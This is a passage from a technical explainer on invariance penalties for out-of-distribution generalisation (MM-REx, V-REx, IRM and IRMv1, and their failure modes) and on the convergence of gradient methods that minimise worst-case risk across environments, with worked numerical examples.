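To find it, write each weight as −γ + p_e, where p_e is at least zero. The p_e must then sum to 1 + mγ, and the weighted risk is

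−γ(R_1 + … + R_m) + p_1 R_1 + … + p_m R_m

This is largest when the worst environment receives the whole 1 + mγ. The objective is therefore

(1 + mγ)·R_max − γ(R_1 + … + R_m) = R_max + γm(R_max − R_mean)

where R_mean is the unweighted average of the m risks. So allowing negative weights is the same as adding a penalty of γm times the gap between the largest risk and the mean risk. At γ = 0 the penalty vanishes and group DRO remains. As γ grows without limit, only models with equal risks keep a finite objective.

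In the running example, environment two is always the worse one, so the objective is (1 + γ)R_2 − γR_1. Because the risk is linear in s, this is the risk of a hypothetical environment with s = 4 + 3γ, and its minimiser has

b2 = 1/(5 + 3γ), b1 = 1 − b2

| γ | b2 | Risk, environment one | Risk, environment two | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.913 | 1.15 |
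| 15 | 0.02 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 1.00 |

Increasing γ lowers the risk at s = 100 but raises both training risks. Choosing γ means guessing how far new environments will lie outside the training range.

The objective stays convex here because R_2 − R_1 is itself convex, which does not hold for risks in general.

### Penalising the variance of the risks

Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler and more stable in practice. Variance risk extrapolation, or V-REx, minimises

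R_1 + … + R_m + λ·Var(R_1, …, R_m)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ERM with equal weight on every environment. The gradient of the objective is a weighted sum of the environments' gradients, in which environment e has weight

1 + (2λ/m)(R_e − R_mean)

An environment whose risk is far enough below the mean therefore gets a negative weight, as in MM-REx, but here the weight changes smoothly with the risks.

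With two environments the variance is (R_1 − R_2)²/4, whereas MM-REx penalises the absolute gap. The difference matters when the gap is small. In the running example the gap is 3·b2² when b1 + b2 = 1, so the V-REx penalty is proportional to the fourth power of b2 and almost vanishes near b2 = 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives

14·b2 + 9λ·b2³ = 4

Reducing b2 to 0.05 takes a λ of about 2,900, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 52,000. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses the square root of the variance as the penalty instead. With two environments, this is half the absolute gap between their risks, so the penalty is again of the MM-REx kind.

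Squaring the gap can also create several minima. Take a model with one parameter θ and risks 2θ² and θ² + 1. Both are convex, but their variance is

(θ² − 1)²/4

which is zero at θ = −1 and θ = 1 and positive between them. The V-REx objective is 3θ² + 1 + λ(θ² − 1)²/4. Up to λ = 6 its only minimum is at θ = 0. Beyond that, θ = 0 becomes a local maximum and two separate minima appear at θ = ±√(1 − 6/λ). MM-REx behaves similarly, with minima at exactly −1 and 1 once γ exceeds 1.

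The example also shows a problem that no optimiser can fix. The risks are 0 and 1 at θ = 0, and both are 2 at θ = ±1, so a strong penalty favours a model that is worse in both environments because its risks are equal. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a related problem that arises when one training context has reliable feedback and the other has noisy feedback. Some changes to the model lower the V-REx objective but raise the risk in the reliable context. The paper proposes treating the reliable context's risk as a constant inside the penalty, so that the penalty can no longer raise that risk to close the gap.

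### When equal risks identify the causal model

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can be enough to recover the causal coefficients. Their theorem assumes that the system is linear, that the inputs include every cause of Y, and that the environments fix inputs at chosen values without changing how Y responds to its causes. For each input, there must be three environments that fix it at different values. If a model has the wrong coefficient on an input, its squared error is a quadratic function of the value at which that input is fixed. A quadratic can take the same value at no more than two points, so the model cannot have equal risks in all three environments.

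The theorem needs the noise in Y to be the same everywhere. Suppose that in the running example this noise has variance 2 in environment one and 1 in environment two, with everything else unchanged. The causal model now has risks of 2 and 1, so a penalty on unequal risks counts against it. The best model with equal risks satisfies

(1 − b2)² = 3·b2²

which gives b2 ≈ 0.37. Equal-weight ERM gives 0.375, so even an unlimited penalty barely reduces the reliance on X2. Krueger and colleagues report the same weakness in their simulations: V-REx performs poorly when the noise in Y differs between environments, while invariant risk minimisation succeeds.

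### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues define invariance through optimal predictions instead of equal risks. They split a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final predictor w, which turns those features into an answer. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the problem

minimise R_1(w∘Φ) + … + R_m(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best predictor on top of Φ in every environment

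where w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. If Φ kept the background of an animal photograph, the best w would differ between countries and the constraint would fail. For squared error, the constraint means that examples with the same features have the same average outcome in every environment. The noise around that average may vary, which is why IRM tolerates the change that defeated V-REx.

This is a two-level problem, because checking the constraint for a single Φ requires solving m smaller minimisations. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from satisfying the equations that define the best linear predictor in each environment. This penalty is smooth, whereas the distance between w and the best predictor jumps as the weight on a spurious feature reaches zero, because the best predictor compensates for a tiny feature with an enormous coefficient.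 A model could still make the penalty small by shrinking Φ and enlarging w without changing any prediction, so they fix w. For linear models, they prove that fixing w at the number 1 loses no invariant predictor.

The resulting objective, IRMv1, is

the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ·(the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The penalty is zero when no environment could reduce its risk by scaling all the predictions up or down.

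For the linear model b1·X1 + b2·X2 in the running example, write T for b1 + b2. The derivative in an environment with parameter s is

2[s(T² − T + b2²) + b2² − b2]

This is zero at both s = 1 and s = 4 only if T² − T + b2² and b2² − b2 are both zero. The second condition requires b2 to be 0 or 1. With b2 = 1 the first has no real solution, and with b2 = 0 it gives b1 = 0 or b1 = 1. The only models that satisfy both conditions are therefore (0, 0), which always predicts zero, and the causal model (1, 0). The causal model has the lower risk, so the minimiser of IRMv1 approaches it as λ grows. The same two solutions remain when the noise in Y has variances 2 and 1.

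The penalty is not convex. It is zero at (0, 0) and (1, 0), but halfway between them, at (0.5, 0), the derivatives are −0.5 and −2, so the penalty is the sum of their squares, 4.25. A convex function could not rise above zero there. For large λ the objective has a local minimum near (0, 0), so gradient descent that starts nearby can stay at an almost useless model. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to the starting point.

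### Non-invariant models that pass the IRMv1 test

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a non-invariant model could satisfy the penalty and also have a low training risk. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found such a model in a small problem. The outcome Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input X1 copies Y but has the wrong sign 10 per cent of the time in every environment. The input X2 also copies Y, but has the wrong sign 20 per cent of the time in the first training environment, 25 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error.

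| Model | Training environment one | Training environment two | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with unrestricted w | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as λ grows without limit | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on X2 more than ERM does, and increasingly so as λ grows. When X1 is 1, IRMv1 predicts about 0.96 if X2 agrees with X1 and 0.29 if it disagrees, compared with 0.94 and 0.45 for ERM. The invariant model predicts 0.8 in both cases.

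Adding training environments cannot exclude the wrong model, because the IRMv1 penalty tests only whether rescaling all the predictions by one factor would improve them, whereas full IRM tests whether applying any function to them would. The IRMv1 test is a single equation per environment. Here that equation is linear in the error rate of X2, so a model that satisfies it at two error rates satisfies it at all of them. Adding environments can still lead IRMv1 to select the invariant model, but only if the average error rate of X2 across the training environments lies between about 29 and 71 per cent.

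The outcome depends on how often each feature is wrong. In the original experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, X1 is wrong 25 per cent of the time, and X2 is wrong 10 per cent of the time in one training environment and 20 per cent in the other. With these error rates, the strict form of IRMv1 finds the invariant model, which has a test loss of 0.375, against 0.985 for ERM. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these error rates and with those in the table. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM with the original rates and performed about as well as ERM with the table's. The exact IRMv1 solution would have done worse than ERM with the table's rates, so imperfect training hid part of the failure.

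Even full IRM can select a worse model when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with a parameter t between −1/6 and 1/3, in which 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2 are both invariant. The first model has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09t. If t is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second model, although its worst loss over all the environments is higher.

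Small estimation errors can also make strict invariance fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the strict form of IRMv1 works and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. No useful model then satisfied the equations exactly, and the method returned the model that always predicts zero. A moderate λ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

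### How many environments the penalties need

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classification problem with unlimited data from each of E environments. The label y is 1 or −1. Some features have a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and a variance that is the same in every environment. Another d_e features, called environmental, have mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which both depend on the environment. The model's input is an invertible transformation of all these features.

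If the transformation is linear and the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of environmental features, d_e, every non-trivial linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. With 100 environmental features, this guarantee requires at least 101 environments. If E is at most d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some solution that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant model, so IRM favours it over the invariant model.

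The proof combines the environmental features into a single number whose usefulness looks constant. It searches for a direction p such that

p·μ_e = σ_e²·c in every environment

for some constant c. These are E equations in d_e unknowns, so a solution exists when E is at most d_e. The combined feature has mean y·σ_e²·c and variance σ_e². The best coefficient for separating two such normal distributions is twice the mean for y = 1 divided by the variance, which is 2c everywhere. The distribution of the feature changes between environments, but the best use of it does not, so IRM has no reason to reject it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a model using only environmental features can even beat the invariant one in training, if those features predict the label strongly enough.

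The running example fits this pattern, with two environments and one spurious feature. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires roughly d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of inputs and r the number of independent features that Φ keeps. With d = 2 and r = 1, that would be three environments, one more than the example needs.

For non-linear models, having more training environments no longer ensures that the penalty removes environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and all the features elsewhere. Nearly all the training data lie close to the training environments, so the IRMv1 penalty is exponentially small in d_e, the dimension of the environmental features. If a new environment's mean is far from all the training means, the model uses all the features on nearly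 all its inputs and makes the same predictions there as ERM. If the environmental features are also associated strongly enough with the wrong label in that environment, the model misclassifies more than about 97 per cent of examples.

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to V-REx and similar penalties. The non-linear theorem proves that such a model exists and scores almost perfectly, but not that gradient descent would find it. Still, a small penalty in training alone does not rule the model out.

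### Results on images

Krueger and colleagues compared the penalties on the two-class coloured digits, with colour mismatch rates of 10 and 20 per cent in training. V-REx reached 68.7 per cent test accuracy, IRMv1 66.9 and MM-REx 66.1, compared with 22.3 for group DRO and 17.1 for ERM. A model trained on grey images reached 73.0 per cent. But the penalised methods used settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned using information from the test environment, which a real user would not have.

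The advantage disappeared when Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only the training environments. They tested this on four data sets from DomainBed, a standard suite for comparing such methods. On DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx scored 52.0, 51.8 and 52.1 per cent. On the other three data sets, V-REx scored from 0.8 points below ERM to 0.5 points above it.

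### Removing a feature or only shrinking it

A penalty's behaviour as its strength grows depends on its shape near zero, where the weight on a spurious feature ought to end up. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse this with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetism as the temperature rises. They study one feature whose coefficient b is the product of two parameters, v1 and v2, as in a very small two-layer network. In slightly changed notation, the objective is

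−a·b + ½(h + λ4·g)·b² + ½(μ + λ2·g)·v1² + ½μ·v2²

The quantity a measures how well the feature predicts the outcome, h is the feature's mean square, and g measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments. The constant μ is weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters. The penalty strength λ2 multiplies v1², a second-order term, and λ4 multiplies b², which is fourth-order because it equals v1²·v2².

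Setting both derivatives to zero gives two equations:

(μ + λ2·g)·v1 = v2·(a − (h + λ4·g)·b)

μ·v2 = v1·(a − (h + λ4·g)·b)

Multiplying them together and cancelling v1·v2 gives the size of the remaining coefficient:

|b| = (|a| − √(μ(μ + λ2·g))) / (h + λ4·g)

or zero if the numerator is negative. The second-order strength λ2 lowers the numerator, so the coefficient reaches exactly zero at λ2 = (a²/μ − μ)/g. The fourth-order strength λ4 only enlarges the denominator, so the coefficient shrinks but never disappears.

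For instance, let a, h and g be 1 and μ be 0.2. Without a penalty, the coefficient is 0.8. A second-order penalty removes the feature at λ2 = 4.8. A fourth-order penalty of the same strength leaves a coefficient of 0.14, and one of strength 100 leaves 0.008. Removing the feature with the second-order penalty depends on weight decay, because the λ2 needed grows without limit as μ approaches zero.

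Wang, He and Cui expand existing objectives in the same way and predict how each will behave.

| Method | What it compares or changes | Lowest-order effect | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean matching (MMD-mean), full CORAL | Average internal features; CORAL adds their covariances | Second | Removes the feature at a finite strength |
| IGA | Gradients of the environments' risks | Second | Removal, with a path that higher-order terms can bend |
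| Covariance-only CORAL, Fishr | Covariances of features; variances of gradients | Fourth | Gradual shrinking |
| V-REx | Risks | Fourth, under a condition given below | Gradual shrinking |
| IRMv1 | Best scalar multiplier | Fourth, then a negative sixth | Uneven path with sharp drops |
| Group DRO | Weights on the risks | Changes existing second- and fourth-order terms | Early reduction, then a plateau above zero |
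| DANN | How well a classifier can identify the environment | Second and fourth, varying during training | Unstable results that depend on the random start |
| Fish, MLDG | Agreement between gradients | Second and fourth, of either sign | Early reduction, then instability |
| ERM, Mixup | No comparison; Mixup trains on blended examples | None | No systematic reduction |

The entry for V-REx holds only if the model that always predicts zero has the same risk in every environment. Otherwise V-REx gains a second-order term, which can encourage or discourage the feature. For IRMv1, the penalty in each environment is zero at b = 0 and at that environment's best coefficient, and it rises and then falls between them. The same shape made the penalty non-convex in the running example.

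In simulations with one such feature, it first appeared at almost exactly the strengths given by the formulas. Networks with one to three hidden layers showed the same types of behaviour, but at different penalty strengths. Wang, He and Cui also trained networks to classify handwritten digits with a bright patch in one corner. The patch predicted the label in training, but this relationship was reversed in the test. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

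When all four training environments contained the same digit images, ERM had a test AUC of 0.215, mean matching 0.734 and V-REx 0.735. Both penalties cut the response to the patch to about 1 per cent or less of its level under ERM, so it hardly mattered whether a penalty removed the response or only shrank it. When the environments contained different images of the same digits, one of the better V-REx settings reached only 0.545. Each environment also had a quarter as many images in that experiment, so either change could have caused the drop. The penalty strengths used for these results ranged from a thousand to a million, so although the theory predicts the type of path, finding the right strength still takes a long search.

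### Losing stable features as well

A penalty can also suppress features that work everywhere, and one cause is sampling error. A stable feature has the same mean in every environment, but its sample averages differ, and mean matching penalises that difference. In simulations by Wang, He and Cui, a mean-matching penalty of strength 100 added about 2.86 to the weight decay on a stable feature with 256 samples per environment, but only 0.05 with 8,192. Under the formula above, with a and h equal to 1 and μ equal to 0.2, the larger increase would cut the feature's coefficient from 0.80 to 0.22, and the smaller would cut it to 0.78.

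Another cause is that a combination of features can be stable even when the individual features are not. Wang, He and Cui built a case in which two features each vary between environments, but their variations cancel when the model uses both equally. Penalising each feature separately removed this useful pair along with the shortcut. A penalty that accounted for the cancellation kept the pair, but it required knowing how the features vary together, which a few training environments do not determine uniquely.

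*DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls the loss of stable information "over-invariance". It defines an over-invariant feature set as a subset of the stable features that predicts the outcome as well as the full set in training but not in the test environment. For example, a model might recognise cows by their horns alone and fail in a country where farmers remove the horns.

One experiment tested for the effect with eight stable and eight spurious inputs. The stable inputs had means of 10 or −10, depending on the label, and standard deviations from 0.1 to 5. Networks trained with IRMv1 and V-REx were much more sensitive to some stable inputs than to others. This is weak evidence against the penalties, because the input with standard deviation 0.1 is enough to identify the label, so a model would gain little from using the others under any objective.

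DivIL, a method from Wang, Zhou and colleagues, adds a second training task that rewards the network for giving similar internal features to altered copies of the same example and different features to other examples. This encourages the network to retain details that the invariance penalty would let it drop. They report that adding DivIL to existing penalties improved results on new environments across 12 data sets of images, text and graphs.

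## Under what convexity and step-size conditions does gradient descent converge?

Gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to the smallest worst-case risk if every environment's risk is convex, the gradients are bounded, and the step size becomes small enough as the number of steps grows. The error after T steps is then at most of order 1/√T. For a single smooth risk it would be of order 1/T, but the maximum of several smooth risks usually has kinks, which rule out the large steps needed for this faster rate. Methods that use every environment's gradient at each step, instead of only the worst one's, can recover the 1/T rate.

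These results cover only optimisation error. They assume that each step computes the risks and gradients exactly from all the data. Gradients estimated from random samples lead to different convergence rates.

### Why the usual step size fails

For a convex function that is smooth with constant L, the standard step size is 1/L. The monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) proves that each step then lowers the function by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2L. After T steps the error is at most 2LD²/T, where D is the distance from the starting point to a minimiser. The step size can stay constant because the gradient shrinks near the minimum, which shortens the moves.

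Near a kink the gradient need not shrink. Take one parameter θ and two environments with risks

R_1(θ) = (θ + 1)² and R_2(θ) = (θ − 1)²

The worst-case risk is (|θ| + 1)². Its minimum is 1, at θ = 0, where the environments tie and the slope jumps from −2 to 2. Gradient descent follows the gradient of whichever environment is currently worst:

from θ > 0, move to θ − 2η(θ + 1)

from θ < 0, move to θ − 2η(θ − 1)

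With η = 0.1 and a starting point of 1, the iterates are 0.6, 0.28, 0.024, −0.181, 0.055, −0.156, … They end up alternating between a and −a, where a − 2η(a + 1) = −a, so a = η/(1 − η). For η = 0.1, a is 1/9, and the worst-case risk stays near 1.235 however long the method runs.

Both risks are smooth with L = 2, so the standard step size would be 1/2. From any positive θ, the first step lands on −1, the minimiser of R_1. The second goes to 1, the minimiser of R_2, and the third returns to −1. The worst-case risk is 4 at both points, even if the method started at θ = 0.1, where the risk is 1.21.

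Ties at the minimum are common. By the multiplier argument that explains why worst-case training keeps spurious features, the solution either minimises one environment's own risk or lies where several environments tie. The solution in the two-variable example with X1 and X2 is of the first kind. There, R_max is smooth with L of about 22.4 and curves upwards by at least 3.57 in every direction. A theorem in *Convex Optimization* therefore guarantees that gradient descent from (0, 0) with step size 1/L brings the error below one millionth within 100 iterations. Minimising the largest excess risk in the same example gives a solution of the second kind, where the two excess risks tie.

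### The subgradient bound

A smaller step size restores convergence. Suppose every R_e is convex, θ* minimises R_max, the starting point is at distance D from θ*, and no gradient is longer than G. Each step computes all m risks, takes the gradient g_t of an environment with the largest risk, and moves from θ_t to θ_t − ηg_t.

The proof first shows that g_t is a subgradient of R_max. For any other θ,

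R_max(θ) ≥ R_e(θ) ≥ R_e(θ_t) + g_t·(θ − θ_t) = R_max(θ_t) + g_t·(θ − θ_t)

where e is the worst environment at θ_t. The second inequality holds because a convex function never falls below its tangent. Setting θ = θ* gives

g_t·(θ_t − θ*) ≥ R_max(θ_t) − R_max(θ*)

The right-hand side is the error at step t. Now let d_t be the distance from θ_t to θ*. Expanding the square after one step gives

d_{t+1}² = d_t² − 2η g_t·(θ_t − θ*) + η²‖g_t‖² ≤ d_t² − 2η·(error at step t) + η²G²

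Rearranging and adding up the first T steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last, so

2η·(sum of the T errors) ≤ D² + Tη²G²

Dividing by 2ηT bounds the average error. By convexity, the error of the averaged parameters is no larger than the average error:

error of the average iterate ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The first term shrinks as the method runs, but the second depends only on the step size. It corresponds to the alternation in the example. The two terms are equal at η = D/(G√T), which minimises their sum and gives

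error of the average iterate ≤ DG/√T

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes (DG/ε)² steps. This count depends on the number of parameters only through D and G, which can grow with it. In the example, starting at θ = 1 gives D = 1 and G = 4, so 10,000 steps of size 0.0025 guarantee an error of at most 0.04.

Choosing the best step size requires knowing D and G, but a wrong guess has a limited effect on the bound. If the step size is too large or too small by a factor of c, the bound grows by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2, which is about 5 for c = 10.

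The gradient of squared error grows with distance from the minimiser, so no bound G on its size holds over the whole space. The usual remedy is to choose a bounded convex region that contains the minimiser and, whenever a step leaves the region, move to the nearest point in it. This projection cannot increase the distance to θ*, so the proof still holds.

### The average, the best and the last iterate

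The proof bounds only the sum of the errors, so it doesn't show that the last one is small. A single step can raise the worst-case risk. In the example with η = 0.1, a step from θ = 0.05 to −0.16 raises the risk from 1.10 to 1.35. The inequality for d_{t+1}² guarantees that a step moves closer to the minimiser only while the error exceeds ηG²/2. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) therefore states the guarantee for the best iterate so far. Tracking that iterate takes little extra computation, since each step already computes all m risks. Averaging works especially well in the example, where the average of 1/9 and −1/9 is exactly the minimiser.

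Zamani and Glineur (2023), in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, worked out how much the last iterate can lose. With the best constant step size for T steps, its error is below

DG·√(1 + log(T)/4)/√(T + 1)

For 10,000 steps, this is about 1.8 times the bound for the average iterate. They also designed a subgradient method whose last iterate has an error of at most DG/√(T + 1), the best possible worst-case guarantee for this class of functions.

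A constant step size also requires choosing T in advance. If the step size η_t varies, the same proof bounds the error of the average weighted by step size:

(D² + G²·(sum of the η_t²)) / (2·(sum of the η_t))

This bound goes to zero if the step sizes shrink to zero but their sum grows without limit. With η_t = D/(G√t), it is at most DG(2 + log T)/(2√T), so not knowing T in advance increases the bound by a logarithmic factor. Shrinking the step sizes to zero also makes the alternation in the example shrink to zero.

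If the minimum value R* is known, the step size can adapt to the error. Polyak's step size,

η_t = (R_max(θ_t) − R*)/‖g_t‖²

is the one that minimises the bound on d_{t+1}². In the example it takes θ from 1 to 0.25, 0.025 and 0.0003 in three steps, without overshooting. Deng, Lan and Lin (2026), in *Uniformly Optimal and Parameter-free First-order Methods for Convex and Function-constrained Optimization*, note that the minimum is often known to be close to zero for models with enough parameters to fit all their training data. For noisy outcomes and a small linear model, R* is usually unknown.

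### Strong convexity

The rate improves to 1/T if every environment's risk is strongly convex. Let α be the curvature that they all have at least. The maximum then has it too, and the tangent inequality gains an extra term:

g_t·(θ_t − θ*) ≥ (error at step t) + (α/2)d_t²

Lacoste-Julien, Schmidt and Bach (2012), in *A simpler approach to obtaining an O(1/t) convergence rate*, use the step sizes η_t = 2/(α(t + 1)). Multiplying the inequality for step t by t then gives

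t·(error at step t) ≤ G²/α + (α/4)[t(t − 1)d_t² − t(t + 1)d_{t+1}²]

When these inequalities are added up, the brackets cancel except for a final negative term. Dividing by the sum of the weights, T(T + 1)/2, leaves

error of the weighted average ≤ 2G²/(α(T + 1))

where iterate t has a weight proportional to t. The older choice, η_t = 1/(αt) with equal weights, gives G²(1 + log T)/(2αT), so emphasising later iterates removes the logarithm. Strong convexity also gives a guarantee for the parameters themselves: the squared distance from the last iterate to θ* is at most 4G²/(α²(T + 1)).

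In the one-parameter example, α is 2, so the bound when starting from 1 is 16/(T + 1). After 10,000 steps this is 0.0016, compared with 0.04 without strong convexity. For a linear model with squared error, α is positive in an environment if no nontrivial linear combination of the inputs is always zero there. For the empirical risk, α is zero in any environment with fewer examples than the model has coefficients.

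### Why one gradient per step is not enough

Without further information, no method can improve these rates by more than a constant factor. The proof in *Convex Optimization* uses a function that is itself a worst-case risk. Take T parameters and T environments, and let environment i have the risk

γ·θ_i + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Each of these risks is smooth and strongly convex. At the starting point, θ = 0, all the environments have the same risk, and the method receives only the first one's gradient. Each later step reveals at most one more coordinate, so at least one coordinate is still zero at each of the first T queries. The worst-case risk therefore remains at least zero, although lowering all the coordinates together would bring it to −γ²/(2αT). For suitable γ and α, the gap between the method's worst-case risk and the minimum is at least DG/(2(1 + √T)). For a fixed α, it is at least G²/(8αT).

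The argument covers methods whose iterates combine the subgradients seen so far. It assumes that there are at least as many parameters as steps and that each step reveals the gradient of a single worst environment. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, object to the resulting 1/ε² step count because treating the maximum risk as an arbitrary function with kinks ignores the smoothness of the individual risks in their least-squares problem. An algorithm can instead compute all m gradients at each step and use the smoothness of each risk.

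### Smoothing the maximum

One way to do this is to replace the maximum with a soft maximum,

R_soft(θ) = μ·log(e^{R_1(θ)/μ} + … + e^{R_m(θ)/μ})

where μ > 0 controls the smoothing. The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most m times that term, so

R_max(θ) ≤ R_soft(θ) ≤ R_max(θ) + μ·log m

The gradient of R_soft is an average of all the environments' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(R_e/μ) for each environment e. Where two environments have nearly equal risks, the weight shifts gradually from one to the other, which smooths the kink in the maximum.

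The curvature of R_soft has two parts. The first is the weighted average of the risks' own curvatures, which is at most L. The second is the spread of the gradients under the weights, divided by μ, which is at most G²/μ. So R_soft is smooth with constant L + G²/μ, and gradient descent can use a step size of 1/(L + G²/μ). In the one-parameter example with μ = 0.1, the constant is 42. Gradient descent with step size 1/42 converges without alternating to θ = 0, where R_soft is 1.069, slightly above the true minimum of 1.

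A smaller μ makes the approximation more accurate but the function less smooth. To keep the approximation error below ε/2, set μ = ε/(2 log m). Plain gradient descent then needs on the order of

(DG/ε)²·log m + LD²/ε

steps, which is no better than the subgradient method. The benefit appears with Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which computes each gradient at a point slightly beyond the current iterate, in the direction of the last move. Its error on a smooth function falls as 1/T² instead of 1/T. On the soft maximum it needs on the order of

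DG·√(log m)/ε + D√(L/ε)

steps. If DG/ε is 1,000, the leading term falls from a million to about a thousand, apart from constants and logarithms.

Manoj and Patel study another smooth substitute, the average of the risks after each is raised to the power p/2. With p = 2 this is the average risk, and as p grows the largest risk dominates. For m environments, p = log₂ m determines the largest root-mean-square error to within a factor of two, so p = 3 is enough for eight environments. Intermediate values of p give a compromise between average and worst-case performance.

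The game between a model player and a weight-setter gives a similar rate without smoothing. The extragradient method takes a trial step for both players, computes the gradients at the trial point, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. It needs on the order of 1/ε steps, which *Solving Convex-Concave Problems with Õ(ε^{-4/(3p+1)}) pth-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) describes as the limit for gradient methods on smooth games in general. For linear risks and parameters confined to a ball, Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2025) reduce the order to 1/ε^{7/9}, up to logarithmic factors, in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*. This was the first improvement on 1/ε in about twenty years. The best known lower bound for deterministic methods is of order 1/ε^{2/3}.

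### Linearising each risk

Nesterov's treatment of max-type functions keeps the kink and simplifies the risks instead. At θ_t, it replaces each risk with its tangent, takes the maximum of the tangents, and adds a penalty on distance. The next iterate minimises

max over e of [R_e(θ_t) + ∇R_e(θ_t)·(θ − θ_t)] + (L/2)‖θ − θ_t‖²

This is a small quadratic programme: a quadratic objective with linear constraints, one per environment. Rewriting it in terms of environment weights shows its connection to gradient descent. The solution has the form

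θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (1/L)·(q_1∇R_1(θ_t) + … + q_m∇R_m(θ_t))

where the non-negative weights q sum to one and maximise

q_1R_1(θ_t) + … + q_mR_m(θ_t) − ‖q_1∇R_1(θ_t) + … + q_m∇R_m(θ_t)‖²/(2L)

So the step size is 1/L, but the direction combines the gradients of several environments. In the one-parameter example, both weights are 1/2 at every θ, and one step of size 1/2 reaches the minimum. With the worst environment's gradient alone, θ jumped endlessly between −1 and 1 at the same step size. One step is enough here because both risks have a curvature of exactly L, which is unusual.

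A short argument shows why the guarantee returns. Since each risk is smooth, the expression being minimised is never below R_max, and at θ_t it equals R_max. A step therefore cannot raise the worst-case risk. The expression also has curvature L, so its value at θ* exceeds its minimum by at least (L/2)d_{t+1}². By convexity, the tangents at θ* lie below the true risks. Combining these facts gives

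error at step t + 1 ≤ (L/2)(d_t² − d_{t+1}²)

Summing over T steps shows that the last iterate has error at most LD²/(2T). This bound requires no averaging and does not depend on G. If the risks are strongly convex, each step multiplies d_t² by at most 1 − α/L, so the number of steps needed to reach error ε grows only as log(1/ε). Without strong convexity, acceleration reduces the number of steps to order D√(L/ε).

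The drawback is having to solve the quadratic programme, which has one weight per environment. With ten hospitals, this takes little time compared with computing ten gradients over all the patients, but with thousands of environments it can take up most of the running time.

The method also requires L as an input. Deng and colleagues use the minimum value instead. When this value is known, each step moves to the nearest point at which every tangent is at or below it, and Nesterov's acceleration is applied. When it is unknown, an outer loop searches for it. Both versions need on the order of 1/√ε gradient evaluations for smooth functions and 1/ε² for functions with kinks, which are the best possible orders. They apply to convex problems with constraints, including minimising the worst-case risk when this is written as finding the smallest M that no R_e exceeds.

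### Many functions and small balls

Each method so far evaluates every risk at every step. This takes a lot of computation when the maximum is over a large number N of functions, for instance when every training example is its own environment. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (Carmon, Jambulapati et al., 2021) reduces the number of full passes over the functions.

Their method minimises the soft maximum within a small ball around the current point, then moves to another ball. If the radius is μ/G, no function changes by more than μ inside the ball, so each soft-maximum weight stays within a factor of e², about 7.4, of its value at the centre. The method computes the weights at the centre in one pass over all N functions. It can then take steps inside the ball with little computation by drawing functions at random according to those weights. The logarithm in the soft maximum would bias these random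 gradients, so the method instead minimises the exponential of the soft maximum, which is a plain sum with the same minimiser.

Covering the distance D from the start to the minimiser one ball of radius r at a time would take about D/r balls. An accelerated method needs only about (D/r)^{2/3}, and since r is proportional to ε, the number of passes is of order 1/ε^{2/3}. Carmon and colleagues prove that no method that queries one function at a time can need fewer passes in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. In their hard example, the functions form a chain and a query to only one of the N functions gives the next link, so finding each link takes a number of queries proportional to N. Minimising an average is easier because the number of queries can grow more slowly than N.

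*A Whole New Ball Game* (Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2023) uses tangents to predict how the weights change, which allows a larger radius of order √(ε/L). The method needs about N(L/ε)^{1/3} + (G/ε)² evaluations when D is 1.

If D, G and L are 1 and ε is 0.001, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the subgradient method makes a million passes over the functions, accelerated descent on the soft maximum makes 1,000, and accelerated linearisation makes about 32. The 2021 ball method makes 100 passes plus 1,000·√N single evaluations, and the 2023 version makes 10 passes plus a million single evaluations. The 2023 method needs fewer evaluations than linearisation only when N exceeds about 46,000, so linearisation is the better choice for a few environments.

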